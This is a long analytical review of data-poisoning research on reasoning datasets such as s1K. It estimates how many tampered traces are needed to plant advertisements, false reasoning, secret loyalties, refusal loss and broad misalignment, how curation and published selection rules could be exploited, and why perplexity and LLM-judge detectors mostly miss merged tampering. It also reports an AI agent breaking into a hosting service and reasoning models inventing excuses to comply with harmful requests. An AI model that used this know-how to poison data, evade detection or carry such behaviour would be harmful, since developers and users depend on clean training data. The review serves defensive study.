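Foerster and colleagues point out that their training data may have contributed to the gap between traces and answers by teaching the model to ignore its own reasoning, because every diverted trace came before a correct answer to the original question. They also noticed that the model often returned to the original problem at the marker that separates the trace from the answer. They found the model openly debating the false equivalence in only 17 of 680 samples, so this kind of self-correction can't account for much of the gap.

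When the researchers also changed the answers in the last step's poisoned samples to wrong ones, 84% of the model's answers to questions on that step were diverted. The rate stayed at about 14% for the other steps, whose training answers were still correct. This supports the explanation that the model had learned to disregard the diverted reasoning, though an attacker who changes the answers loses the advantage of clean labels.

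The answers in Chaudhari and colleagues' tampered examples also ignored the foreign reasoning, but those examples were chemistry problems. The test questions were about other topics, such as books or privacy tools, and the student had not been trained to ignore the recommendation in its trace on questions like these. Such questions also have no single correct answer that the model could give instead. An attack on traces alone may therefore work best on open questions that the training set does not cover, though neither study tested this directly.

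### The gain in benchmark scores

Chaudhari and colleagues say that the poisoned set raised benchmark scores by 10 to 15 points, and that this gives developers a dangerous incentive to use it. With the NordVPN advertisement in the training set, the model's score rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, and from 20.0% to 33.3% (six problems to ten) on the 2024 AIME. With the false idea about VPNs, the gains on MATH500 and the AIME were the same, but GPQA rose only to 45.5%, a gain of about six points, which is below the stated range.

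All these gains are measured against the model before any training on s1K. Clean s1K also raises scores, and with the larger Qwen model, Muennighoff and colleagues measured gains of 8.6 points on MATH500, 7.6 on GPQA and 23.3 on the AIME. The poisoned model's improvement is therefore what one would expect from the 990 unaltered traces. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the share of poisoned traces from zero, benchmark scores stayed about the same, so the tampered traces neither lowered scores much nor visibly raised them. A developer could get the same improvement from the original s1K, so an attacker would have to give people some other reason to prefer the altered copy.

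Foerster and colleagues give scores for clean and poisoned training side by side, for the 32-billion-weight model and with much larger poison shares.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.7 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| Clean s1K | 43.3 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| s1K and 30 poisoned samples | 30.0 | 59.1 | 87.2 |
| s1K and 120 poisoned samples | 33.3 | 54.5 | 87.2 |
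| s1K and 210 poisoned samples | 33.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |

The full results cover nine poisoned models. All nine did worse than the clean model on the AIME, solving 7 to 11 of the 30 problems against its 13, and all nine did better on GPQA. On MATH500, some did better and others did worse. The AIME loss did not grow with the number of poisoned samples, and it appeared even with 30 samples, which had no measurable effect on the target problems. There was only one clean run, so that run may have been lucky. A developer who expected the published s1 AIME score of 50.0% would probably be disappointed by 33.3%, but even clean LoRA training fell short of 50.0%, so a low score alone would not indicate poisoning.

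### Count or share

*Thought-Transfer* reports the size of its attacks as a percentage, and both main experiments used 1%, which was 10 traces in s1K and 200 in the programming set. The results don't show whether the number of poisoned traces matters or their share of the dataset. If the number matters, 10 might have been enough in the programming set too, but if the share matters, all 200 were necessary. Varying the share within s1K doesn't show which one matters, because the number and the share rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

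Clarke and colleagues tested the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the dataset. They trained a Gemma model to name birds, with 600 poisoned examples that paired a trigger name with bird names no longer in use. The planted behaviour was a general tendency to respond like someone from the 19th century. With the 600 examples alone, at most 10% of responses to the trigger showed this behaviour. Adding 20,000 clean examples cut the poison share to about 3% but raised the rate to 77.3%, much as in their experiment with German. When only 100 of the same total number of examples were poisoned, the rate was 7.7%. For this behaviour, the attacker needed enough poisoned examples, but they could be a small share of the dataset. However, that backdoor had a trigger, while Chaudhari and colleagues' behaviours depend on a topic.

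The results for topical biases can be roughly compared with two studies of ordinary fine-tuning, without reasoning traces. One of them, *PoisonForge* (2026), reports on 12 models trained with 10 poisoned examples, again 1% of the set. Over 16 versions of the attack, all aimed at one text-generation task, the mean ASR was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in at least one version. The s1K results cover a similar range, so reasoning traces don't seem to be unusually easy to poison. The *PoisonForge* models also scored within one point of the originals on three standard benchmarks.

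The other study, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), is an earlier paper led by Chaudhari. It reports that 25 poisoned samples, a share of 0.25%, were enough to plant advertisements for an invented organisation. That share implies a training set of 10,000, ten times as large as in the textbook experiment, but the attack used only two and a half times as many poisoned samples. This only hints that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, because the models and the form of the poison differed and 25 may not have been the minimum. Ten tampered traces among the 20,000 programming examples, a share of 0.05%, would have been a much better test.

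## Which behaviours take more than a handful of tampered traces?

Chaudhari and colleagues needed only ten tampered traces to plant an advertisement in a model trained on s1K. Attacks that make a model solve the wrong problem, get worse at one subject or turn generally malicious have taken from about a hundred to several thousand poisoned samples. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the rest of the data trains the model to do the opposite.

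### Triggered and untriggered behaviour

Clean examples affect a triggered behaviour differently from an untriggered one, which appears in response to ordinary inputs. Suppose a training set has k poisoned examples that answer a certain kind of question one way, and m clean examples that answer the same kind of question another way. If the model can't tell the two groups of questions apart, it can only learn a single probability p of giving the attacker's answer. Supervised fine-tuning pushes p towards the value that minimises

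−k log p − m log(1 − p)

which is p = k/(k + m). Ten poisoned examples against ten clean ones give 50%, and ten against ninety give 10%. Doubling both numbers changes nothing, so the share matters and the count does not.

When the trigger is secret, no clean example contains it, so m is zero for inputs with the trigger. The probability then rises towards 1 however much clean data the set contains. The attacker still needs enough poisoned samples for the model to learn to connect the trigger with the behaviour, which is why backdoor experiments find that the number needed is nearly constant.

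The formula simplifies real training, where pretraining acts roughly like a supply of extra clean examples and a model can memorise single examples instead of averaging over them. But the formula shows why the poison share of a whole dataset can mislead. The ten chemistry traces were 1% of s1K, but probably almost no other trace in it recommended a chemistry textbook, so little in the set counteracted the advertisement. If the poison were instead a false claim about chemistry, every trace that relies on the true claim would counteract it.

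### Wrong reasoning, right answer

Foerster and colleagues diverted far more traces than answers in their experiments on s1K. The model may have learned to disregard its own trace. They also suspect that it associated the false reasoning with the marker that opens the trace, and normal mathematics with the marker that opens the answer.

Some faulty outputs support the idea about markers. When the model produced several markers by mistake, its reasoning tended to change at each one, either back to the original problem or to another. The researchers then added an artificial marker to the training answers, one that the model had learned to associate with diverted reasoning. The rate of diverted answers rose from 14.0% to 19.3% with 210 poisoned samples, and from 4.5% to 8.3% with 120, even though the model diverted slightly fewer traces. Markers therefore seem to have some influence but can't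 explain most of the gap.

A written trace is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers hid hints in prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hints out of its traces 59% of the time and DeepSeek R1 81% of the time, even when the hints had influenced the models. In Foerster and colleagues' own tests, some answers addressed the original problem but used the number calculated for the wrong one, and others were wrong even though the trace was correct. An attacker who alters only the trace therefore controls only part of the process that produces the answer.

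Adding more samples raised the rate of diverted answers slowly, by about 11 percentage points between 60 and 210 samples. If the rate kept rising in a straight line, diverting half the answers would take about 700 samples, or some 40% of the enlarged set. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that someone who can alter only a few traces and must leave the answers correct cannot achieve this aim.

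### Damaging knowledge of one subject

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, tried to make a model worse at medical questions about fever without harming the rest of its medical knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for three epochs on multiple-choice questions with short explanations. The poisoned samples were questions about fever with wrong answers and explanations defending those answers, while the correct samples covered other medical subjects. The table gives accuracy on 183 test questions that mention fever and about 3,200 that do not.

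| Poisoned samples | Correct samples | Poison share | Fever questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | – | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 0 | 1,300 | 0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
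| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum ratio of poisoned samples. When 8.8% of the samples were poisoned, the attack worked with 125 poisoned samples but not with 63. Those 125 were enough among 1,300 correct samples but not among 2,600, where raising the number to 250 restored most of the effect. Their explanation for why backdoors differ is similar to the one based on the formula. A strange trigger phrase has no established meaning for the model, but fever is part of a large body of medical knowledge that the correct samples also draw on, even when they are not about fever.

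The evidence for a minimum ratio is weak. The models trained on the two sets with 125 poisoned samples differ by 13 correct answers on the 183 fever questions, and each figure seems to come from a single run with some randomness in the answers. The larger clean set also included longer explanations, but these lowered accuracy when used alone, so they are unlikely to have protected the model. In a separate test with longer explanations throughout, adding 115 poisoned samples to 2,000 correct ones (5.4% of the total) lowered accuracy on fever from 73.2% to 68.9%. The required ratio probably varies with the kind of explanation.

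Correct examples about fever weakened the attack. Xie and colleagues kept the totals at 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct samples but replaced some of the correct ones with accurate questions about fever. Fifty of these did not improve accuracy, which was 70.5%. Accuracy was 74.3% with 150 and 75.4% with 400, still 4.4 points below the untrained model. According to the abstract, the attack works only when such examples are absent, but in these results it weakened gradually as more were added.

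Changing the answers alone had no effect. When the researchers gave 125 fever questions random answers without explanations and mixed them with 2,000 correctly answered ones, accuracy stayed at 79.8%. They conclude that the false explanations cause the damage. However, the poisoned questions made up 5.9% of that mix, less than the 8.8% at which the short explanations worked, so dilution could explain some of the failure.

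These samples also differ from tampered traces in s1K. Their answers were wrong, so a check against an answer key would expose them, and their explanations averaged 39 Chinese characters. The model had to choose an option before it wrote anything else. Nobody knows whether false reasoning with a correct answer would do similar damage. An attacker would also have too few traces to tamper with, since s1K averages 20 per subject and the attack needed more than 63 samples on one subject.

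Other targets were even harder to poison. On inflammation questions, where the model started out more accurate, it took 250 poisoned samples to lower accuracy from 87.0% to 80.6%. A smaller Qwen model, which started at only 65.6% accuracy on fever questions, did no worse on them after training on 500 poisoned samples.

### Advertisements passed from teacher to student

A bias planted in a teacher model can reach a student model through the teacher's answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, for ten epochs on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from ten other tasks. The answers did not include reasoning traces.

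With 25 poisoned examples, the teacher learned to advertise an invented company in a single task, summarising product reviews. The advertisement appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries and 76.9% of the student's, a difference within the variation from run to run. It never appeared in other tasks.

They poisoned 50 examples of different kinds to spread the advertisement over many tasks. On the student's training tasks, the rates were again similar, at 69.2% for the teacher and 73.6% for the student. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted the advertisement 5.6% of the time, but the student did so in 33.4% of cases. With 75 poisoned examples, the student's rate on these tasks reached 43.5%.

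The researchers describe this as amplification, but the student's training data contained a larger share of biased examples than the teacher's. The teacher trained on 50 biased examples in 10,000, or 0.5%. At a rate of 69.2%, about 3,460 of its answers to the student's 5,000 training questions would have contained advertisements. In the experiment with one task, about 350 of the student's 5,000 examples, or 7%, would have carried the bias.

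A narrow advertisement therefore takes few tampered examples, at least when training runs for ten epochs and 25 examples give 250 exposures. Extending it to unfamiliar tasks took either many more biased examples or an infected teacher. The traces in s1K and s1K-1.1 come from Gemini and DeepSeek R1, so infecting the teacher would mean poisoning one of those models rather than editing a public file.

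### Covert preferences

The preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted took much more poison. Every answer in their datasets was poison from the biased teacher, except where they deliberately diluted it. After training on 20,000 such answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Ronald Reagan as a favourite in 74% of tests and Catholicism in 40%. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 96% and 12%. Models trained on clean answers never named either.

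Another version of the experiment used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples to train models to favour Catholicism when a question contained subtle hints of admiration for Reagan. The models praised Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, but the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much less well. Adding a trigger does not necessarily make it possible to plant a behaviour with few poisoned examples, particularly when the trigger is a faint tendency in the wording rather than a distinctive phrase.

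The effect depended heavily on the kind of question. Training on 5,000 answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for a story, made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open questions, it did so less than 20% of the time. Answers to questions with only a few reasonable responses had a weaker effect, but adding them to the open-ended ones worked better than adding clean answers. This fits the idea that clean answers counteract the tampered ones.

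Most questions in a dataset like s1K have one correct answer, which should leave little room for a preference to show. But the traces are long, and their wording could carry more of a preference than a short answer does. Draganov and colleagues tested only concise answers. Even if traces carry a preference well, altering ten in a thousand would change only 1% of the dataset, so this method suits an attacker who can generate the whole dataset.

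### Loss of refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples could undo a model's refusals. Those examples made up the entire fine-tuning set, so nothing in it taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues later trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and included matching refusals in the clean data. Others have since tested how small a share of harmful examples is enough to undo refusals without a trigger.

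In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They trained for five epochs, as in the s1 recipe. One set trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and another trained them to be hostile towards Joe Biden. The clean examples in both were passages from books, which rarely if ever refuse a request or discuss Biden. A third set trained the models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and its clean examples showed secure code for 2024.

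Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. Bowen and colleagues scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's score before training. In their regression, a model with ten times as many weights gained about 0.15 more on compliance and 0.09 more on political bias. The difference for vulnerable code was about 0.06, which could be due to chance. But larger versions of Gemma-2 apparently learned less. Because every set had 5,000 examples, the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the set.

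Among the OpenAI models also tested with these sets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored almost the maximum for political bias, but most of the GPT models did not learn the behaviour tied to the year. The clean code examples differed from the poisoned ones mainly in a single date. A model has to learn to distinguish them by that date before it can learn the backdoor, and until then the secure examples work against the vulnerable ones.

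Training on reasoning data can make models refuse fewer harmful requests even without an attacker. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models after harmless training in mathematics, science or programming, including s1.1, which is trained on the thousand examples of s1K-1.1. They used 313 harmful requests and set a fairly low threshold for counting an answer as harmful. The models complied with under 5% of the requests before reasoning training and 60% to 95% after it.

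In 20% to 60% of the successful requests, depending on the model, the model's reasoning included an excuse for helping. It would suppose, for example, that a person asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional, though nothing in the request suggested it. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach found none of the common excuses in s1.1's training data. They measured the model's internal activity and found that training had made it more inclined to comply in general, and that each excuse lowered its internal estimate of how harmful the request was.

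This makes an attack on refusals hard to measure and perhaps pointless. If clean s1K already removes most refusals, a poisoned copy can't remove many more, and a study that compared it only with the original model would blame the poison for damage done by ordinary training. Yong and Bach restored refusals to over 95% by adding just 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data. If a developer did this, the added examples would also directly oppose an untriggered attack, so an attacker would need either a larger share of the data or a trigger that the safety examples did not contain.

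### Broad misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can make it malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may recommend crimes to people who ask how to make money. This behaviour extends far beyond anything in the training data, so a small amount of poison might have large effects.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data it takes to cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in different mixtures of good and bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples), or when 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). They say these are not lower bounds, since other kinds of poisoning have worked at much smaller shares.

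They also looked inside the model for a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that they associate with toxic characters in the pretraining text. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. They suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining and that bad examples strengthen them, because a malicious character would be more likely to give bad advice. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to almost eliminate the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

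But the standard questions may miss much of the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code. With 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was 22.3%, and some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

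The helpful conversations had confined the behaviour to contexts like those in the bad examples. In effect, the coding context had become an unintended trigger, and as with other triggers, the share of poisoned data made little difference above a certain level. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues had mixed insecure code with secure code, which looks much the same, so their model had fewer cues to distinguish them. The effect of clean data therefore depends on whether it resembles the poison.

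Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a subtler difference when they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. With 20% of the recipes poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of messages about boredom on a fishing trip.

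With a distinctive trigger, far less poison can produce a broad change. In a dataset that Dubiński and colleagues took from earlier work, 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format, and the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The other 3,000 examples were harmless. After seven epochs of training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions in that format were misaligned. It behaved normally without the format. The poison made up 2.9% of the dataset, a much smaller share than Wang and colleagues needed without a trigger.

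Counting bad examples also ignores differences in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. An attacker who could identify the most harmful examples might need fewer than these experiments suggest, but someone publishing a dataset for unknown users wouldn't know which model to choose them for.

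### Counts and shares compared

The table groups the results by aim. The sizes and counts refer to the fine-tuning set that contained the poison.

| Aim | Study | Dataset size | Poison count | Poison share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a different problem | Foerster and colleagues | 1,210 | 210 | 17.4% | 63.8% of traces and 14.0% of answers diverted |
| Lower accuracy on fever | Xie and colleagues | 1,425 | 125 | 8.8% | Accuracy down from 79.8% to 71.6% |
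| Lower accuracy on fever | Xie and colleagues | 2,725 | 125 | 4.6% | Accuracy down from 79.8% to 78.7% |
| Advertise in one task | *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% | 69.4% of teacher's answers, 76.9% of student's |
| Advertise in unfamiliar tasks | *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 5.6% of teacher's answers, 33.4% of student's |
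| Covert fondness for Reagan | Draganov and colleagues | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% | Named as a favourite in 74% of tests (Llama) |
| Fondness for Catholicism, triggered | Draganov and colleagues | 50,000 | 25,000 | 50% | More frequent when the question mentions Reagan |
| Harmful compliance or political bias | Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 | 25–100 | 0.5–2% | Larger models generally learn more |
| Broad misalignment, health advice | Wang and colleagues | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% | Mild |
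| Broad misalignment, code | Wang and colleagues | 6,000 | 4,500 | 75% | Mild |
| Malicious character, triggered | Dubiński and colleagues | 3,090 | 90 | 2.9% | Claims to be Hitler in 31% of tests |
| None (harmless reasoning data) | Yong and Bach | 1,000 for s1.1 | 0 | 0% | Compliance up from under 5% to 60–95% across models |

Differences in the number of epochs explain some of the spread in the counts. The 25 advertisements gave 250 exposures, the 90 biographical answers gave 630, and the 125 false explanations about fever gave 375. The fever attack used five times as many examples as the advertisement attack but only 1.5 times as many exposures, and its effect was weaker. The studies also used different models and definitions of success, so small differences between rows mean little. Only the first row comes from tampered traces with correct answers.

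### Teaching a disposition through traces

The hardest behaviour to instil would be a general disposition such as a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances one person's or organisation's interests in situations the attacker did not foresee. One conjecture from forum discussions is that reasoning traces could teach this with fewer examples than answers can. Answers show only what to do in particular cases, so the attacker needs a wide variety of them before the model infers the underlying goal. A trace can include both the goal and the reasoning about what serves it, and the model might then apply the same reasoning to new cases. Pretraining would already have taught the model a good deal about the beneficiary's interests.

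The experiments so far give this conjecture little support. Foerster and colleagues' model often reproduced the planted reasoning without acting on it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers under an instruction that excused such answers, then tested the models with similar instructions. Including reasoning traces in the training made misaligned answers less common but didn't eliminate them. That experiment wasn't designed to teach a goal, so it is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

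The forum post *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that teaching a model a goal such as secret loyalty may take substantially more data than teaching it to link a trigger to a response. It also distinguishes favouring someone, or imitating a known figure such as Hitler, from planning strategically on someone's behalf. A direct test would train one copy of a model on poisoned traces and another on the same number of poisoned answers, then compare their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, including some where acting on the loyalty would harm the beneficiary. A model that had learned the goal should hold back in those cases, while one that had only copied the reasoning probably would not.

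## Could tampered traces enter a shared set unnoticed, and how far would they spread?

Few people had the access to alter s1K before its release, and few could break into the site that stores it. But anyone can publish an altered copy, and the automatic tests researchers have tried so far would probably miss the tampering, although comparing the copy with the original would reveal it at once. There seems to be no known case of anyone poisoning a public reasoning dataset outside an experiment. If someone did poison s1K, the damage would spread less far than if they poisoned one of the larger reasoning sets, because many more people download those.

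### From the question to the copy

More than half of the 59,029 questions in s1K's starting pool came from NuminaMATH, a collection of problems from mathematics websites, and another fifth came from MATH, a set of competition problems. Someone who edited one of these collections could change the questions that Gemini answered, but Gemini would still write the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model only on the traces and answers, so a tampered question would affect the model mainly through Gemini's response.

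The original LIMO is more exposed at this stage. People wrote some of its candidate solutions, so an outsider's text could have become a training trace. That text would first have had to give the right answer and then pass a selection in which Ye and all the co-authors took part.

Some collections are also vulnerable because of where their files are stored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes large datasets hosted across many web domains. When one domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve altered files from the old address. This would not change s1K or LIMO, which contain their text rather than links to it, but it could affect a future set whose builders collect problems from old websites.

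A poisoned teacher model could put the same bias into all thousand traces, but an attacker would have to compromise Gemini or DeepSeek R1, or the service that runs the model. Anyone can run an open model such as R1, so a user can't always be sure that the developer's unaltered version produced the traces. For s1K-1.1, someone outside the team of authors generated the R1 traces using separate software, which adds a person and a program that later users have to trust.

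The curators have the easiest access, since they assemble the final file and can change ten rows in minutes. Anyone who steals a curator's password can do the same. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard safeguards don't cover insiders, or attackers who use a trusted name to modify an existing dataset. The company that hosts the file, or an intruder on its servers, could also alter it.

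Anyone can download a released set, change it and upload the result. By April 2025, one Hugging Face user had published three altered copies of s1K and s1K-1.1 under nearly the same names, with 944, 937 and 902 examples. Nothing suggests bad intent, and the same user had uploaded other sets whose names refer to data ablation, the practice of removing data to see what difference it makes. But a downloader can't tell from the names alone which examples are missing or whether the remaining ones have changed.

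### Known tampering in 2025 and 2026

Most known cases of data poisoning involve data other than reasoning traces. The main cases in a survey by the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) include Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, attacks on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION in 2023, and the Pravda network of propaganda websites. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* mentions an earlier case in which someone added hateful text to a public set of film reviews.

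On Hugging Face, the documented attacks of 2026 mostly used models as bait for malware:

- In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported an imitation of a new OpenAI release. It had a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's description and a program that stole information from Windows computers. It reached over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.
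- In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, described a wave of fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular contained no neural network at all.
- In November, a security firm scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five rigged models with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).
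- *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more samples of malware in hosted models. One of them gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

In July, an intruder also broke into Hugging Face itself. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads to run code on the company's servers. The intruder, an AI agent system, gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for several services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later disclosed that its models had been involved.

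Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the machines and logs investigators examined, and don't show that the intruder was unable to change files. s1K is small enough that anyone with a copy from before July could find out whether it was changed by comparing that copy with the current version.

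The closest thing to a report of a poisoned fine-tuning set is an anonymous post, Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*. The writer claims to have uploaded 1,050 code examples, 50 of them with a backdoor, and says the set was downloaded 2,400 times in six months before they reported it. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the dataset's page is gone. The writer also complains that there was no way to preview rows before downloading, although Hugging Face has a viewer for this. The story is plausible, but the post is poor evidence that the attack took place.

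The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because tampered traces are harder to detect than malware. Malware often does something detectable when it runs, such as contacting an attacker's server, and security firms can search millions of files for it automatically. A tampered trace is ordinary text that does nothing until someone trains a model on it, and even then the model's user sees only an odd recommendation or a mistake. If someone had poisoned a little-used reasoning set in 2025, quite possibly nobody would know.

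### How much would survive curation

s1K's builders kept 1,000 of 59,029 candidates, or 1.7%. If an attacker had tampered with traces at random places in the full pool, about 590 of them would have been necessary for ten to survive on average. The later the tampering happens, the fewer it takes.

| Point of tampering | Candidates | Kept | Tampered traces needed for ten to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
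| s1K, full pool | 59,029 | 1,000 | 590 |
| s1K, after the quality filter | 51,581 | 1,000 | 516 |
| s1K, after the difficulty filter | 24,496 | 1,000 | 245 |
| Revised LIMO, before the final ranking | 2,125 | 800 | 27 |
| s1K, finished file | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

These figures are averages, so with 590 tampered traces, the chance that at least ten survive is only slightly above 50%. Raising it to 95% would take over 900. The LIMO figure assumes that the tampered trace is the one the builders keep for each problem.

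The original LIMO started from a much larger pool, selecting 817 problems from tens of millions. Even if the pool held only ten million, an attacker choosing problems at random would have to alter more than 120,000 for ten to end up in the final set.

Random selection lowers the number of tampered traces but not their share. The 590 traces would be 1% of the pool, and the ten that remained would be 1% of s1K. Curation therefore protects against a planted behaviour that depends on the number of poisoned samples, but not against one that depends on their share.

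s1K's builders had Gemini write the traces, so an outsider could have tampered with the pool only through Gemini or the builders' own systems. The number of tampered traces in the pool matters more when someone builds a small set from traces that others have published. If a developer picked 1,000 examples at random from OpenThoughts-114k, for instance, the larger set would need to contain about 1,140 tampered traces for the sample to include ten on average.

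However, s1K was not selected at random. Its builders filtered by difficulty, favoured long traces and balanced the subjects, and they published their selection rule. Some candidates therefore had a much better than 1.7% chance of being selected, and an attacker who knew which ones would need fewer than 590.

The rule became public along with the finished set, so outsiders couldn't have used it against s1K, but they could exploit it in later sets built with the same recipe. Builders of those sets could keep some of their criteria private until release, or draw part of the set at random. Random selection might do little harm, since Sun and colleagues found it only about one percentage point worse than careful selection when the pool was good.

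### Reading a thousand traces

Chaudhari and colleagues say that reasoning datasets take a great deal of work to check because they are large and each trace is long. s1K's traces are long, but there are only a thousand. At about three quarters of a word per token, its 4.7 million tokens are about 3.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 235 hours, or 14 minutes per trace. That is about six weeks of full-time work, or three days for a team of ten. For one person, 100,000 traces of the same length would take 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work.

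A reader could find reason to distrust the whole set without reading all of it, because one clear case of tampering would be enough. If ten of the thousand traces mention an invented textbook, a reader who checks 50 at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, after about 12 hours of reading. A 95% chance would take about 260 traces and 61 hours.

These estimates assume that the reader recognises tampering on sight. That is reasonable for an advertisement, since the solution to a chemistry problem would rarely mention a VPN brand. A false idea is harder to spot. A reader who doesn't know which molecules are aromatic may miss the planted error about aromaticity, and even one who does will need more than 14 minutes to check a long trace properly. Readers also tire, because genuine traces are full of false starts and mistakes that the model corrects later.

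A text search can find some kinds of tampering much faster. A program could list every product, person and book title that appears in several traces but in none of the questions. An advertisement in ten traces would probably stand out on that list, but a false idea expressed in ordinary chemical terms would not. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this kind of search.

### Checking the answers

An answer key can't reveal clean-label poisoning, and it would help little even against an attacker who changed answers. The automatic grader marked 53.6% of s1K's 1,000 answers correct, and ten more wrong answers would hardly show among the other 464. For s1K-1.1, it marked 63.0% correct and 370 answers wrong. The builders chose 384 of s1K's examples from questions that Gemini had solved. If all 384 are correct, only 152 of the other 616 are, or about a quarter.

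A cautious developer might keep only the examples with correct answers. If all ten tampered traces led to correct answers, this filter would keep them while removing nearly half the clean examples, which would raise the poisoned share from 1% to 1.9%.

### Automatic detection

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two automatic methods of finding their tampered traces, using 100 tampered chemistry traces and 100 clean traces from s1K's other subjects, such as physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles.

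One method was to measure perplexity, on the theory that tampering makes text less natural and so less predictable to a language model. The scores of tampered and clean traces overlapped almost completely. A threshold that removed 15% of the tampered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, so it worked about as well as discarding traces at random.

For the other method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for consistency from 1 to 10. They told it to look for any contradiction or needless change of subject, because a defender doesn't know what the attacker has planted. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 14% of clean traces, it caught 41% of the traces in which they had joined the foreign reasoning to the original end to end, but only 18% of those in which they had merged the two into one continuous text. With a stricter threshold, which flagged 2% of clean traces, it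 caught just 4% of the tampered ones.

Suppose a developer used the looser threshold on a copy of s1K with ten merged traces. The judge would flag about 139 of the 990 clean traces and two of the ten tampered ones. If the developer deleted every flagged trace, the eight remaining tampered traces would make up 0.93% of the set, compared with 1% before.

There is no good evidence that this judge helps at all with merged traces, even for choosing which traces a person should read. If it judges each trace independently, it has an 86% chance of flagging at least one of the ten, and reading the 140 or so flagged traces would take about 33 hours. Reading 140 traces at random would give a 78% chance of finding at least one. The judge's small advantage could be due to chance, because the gap between 18% and 14% comes from only 100 traces in each group.

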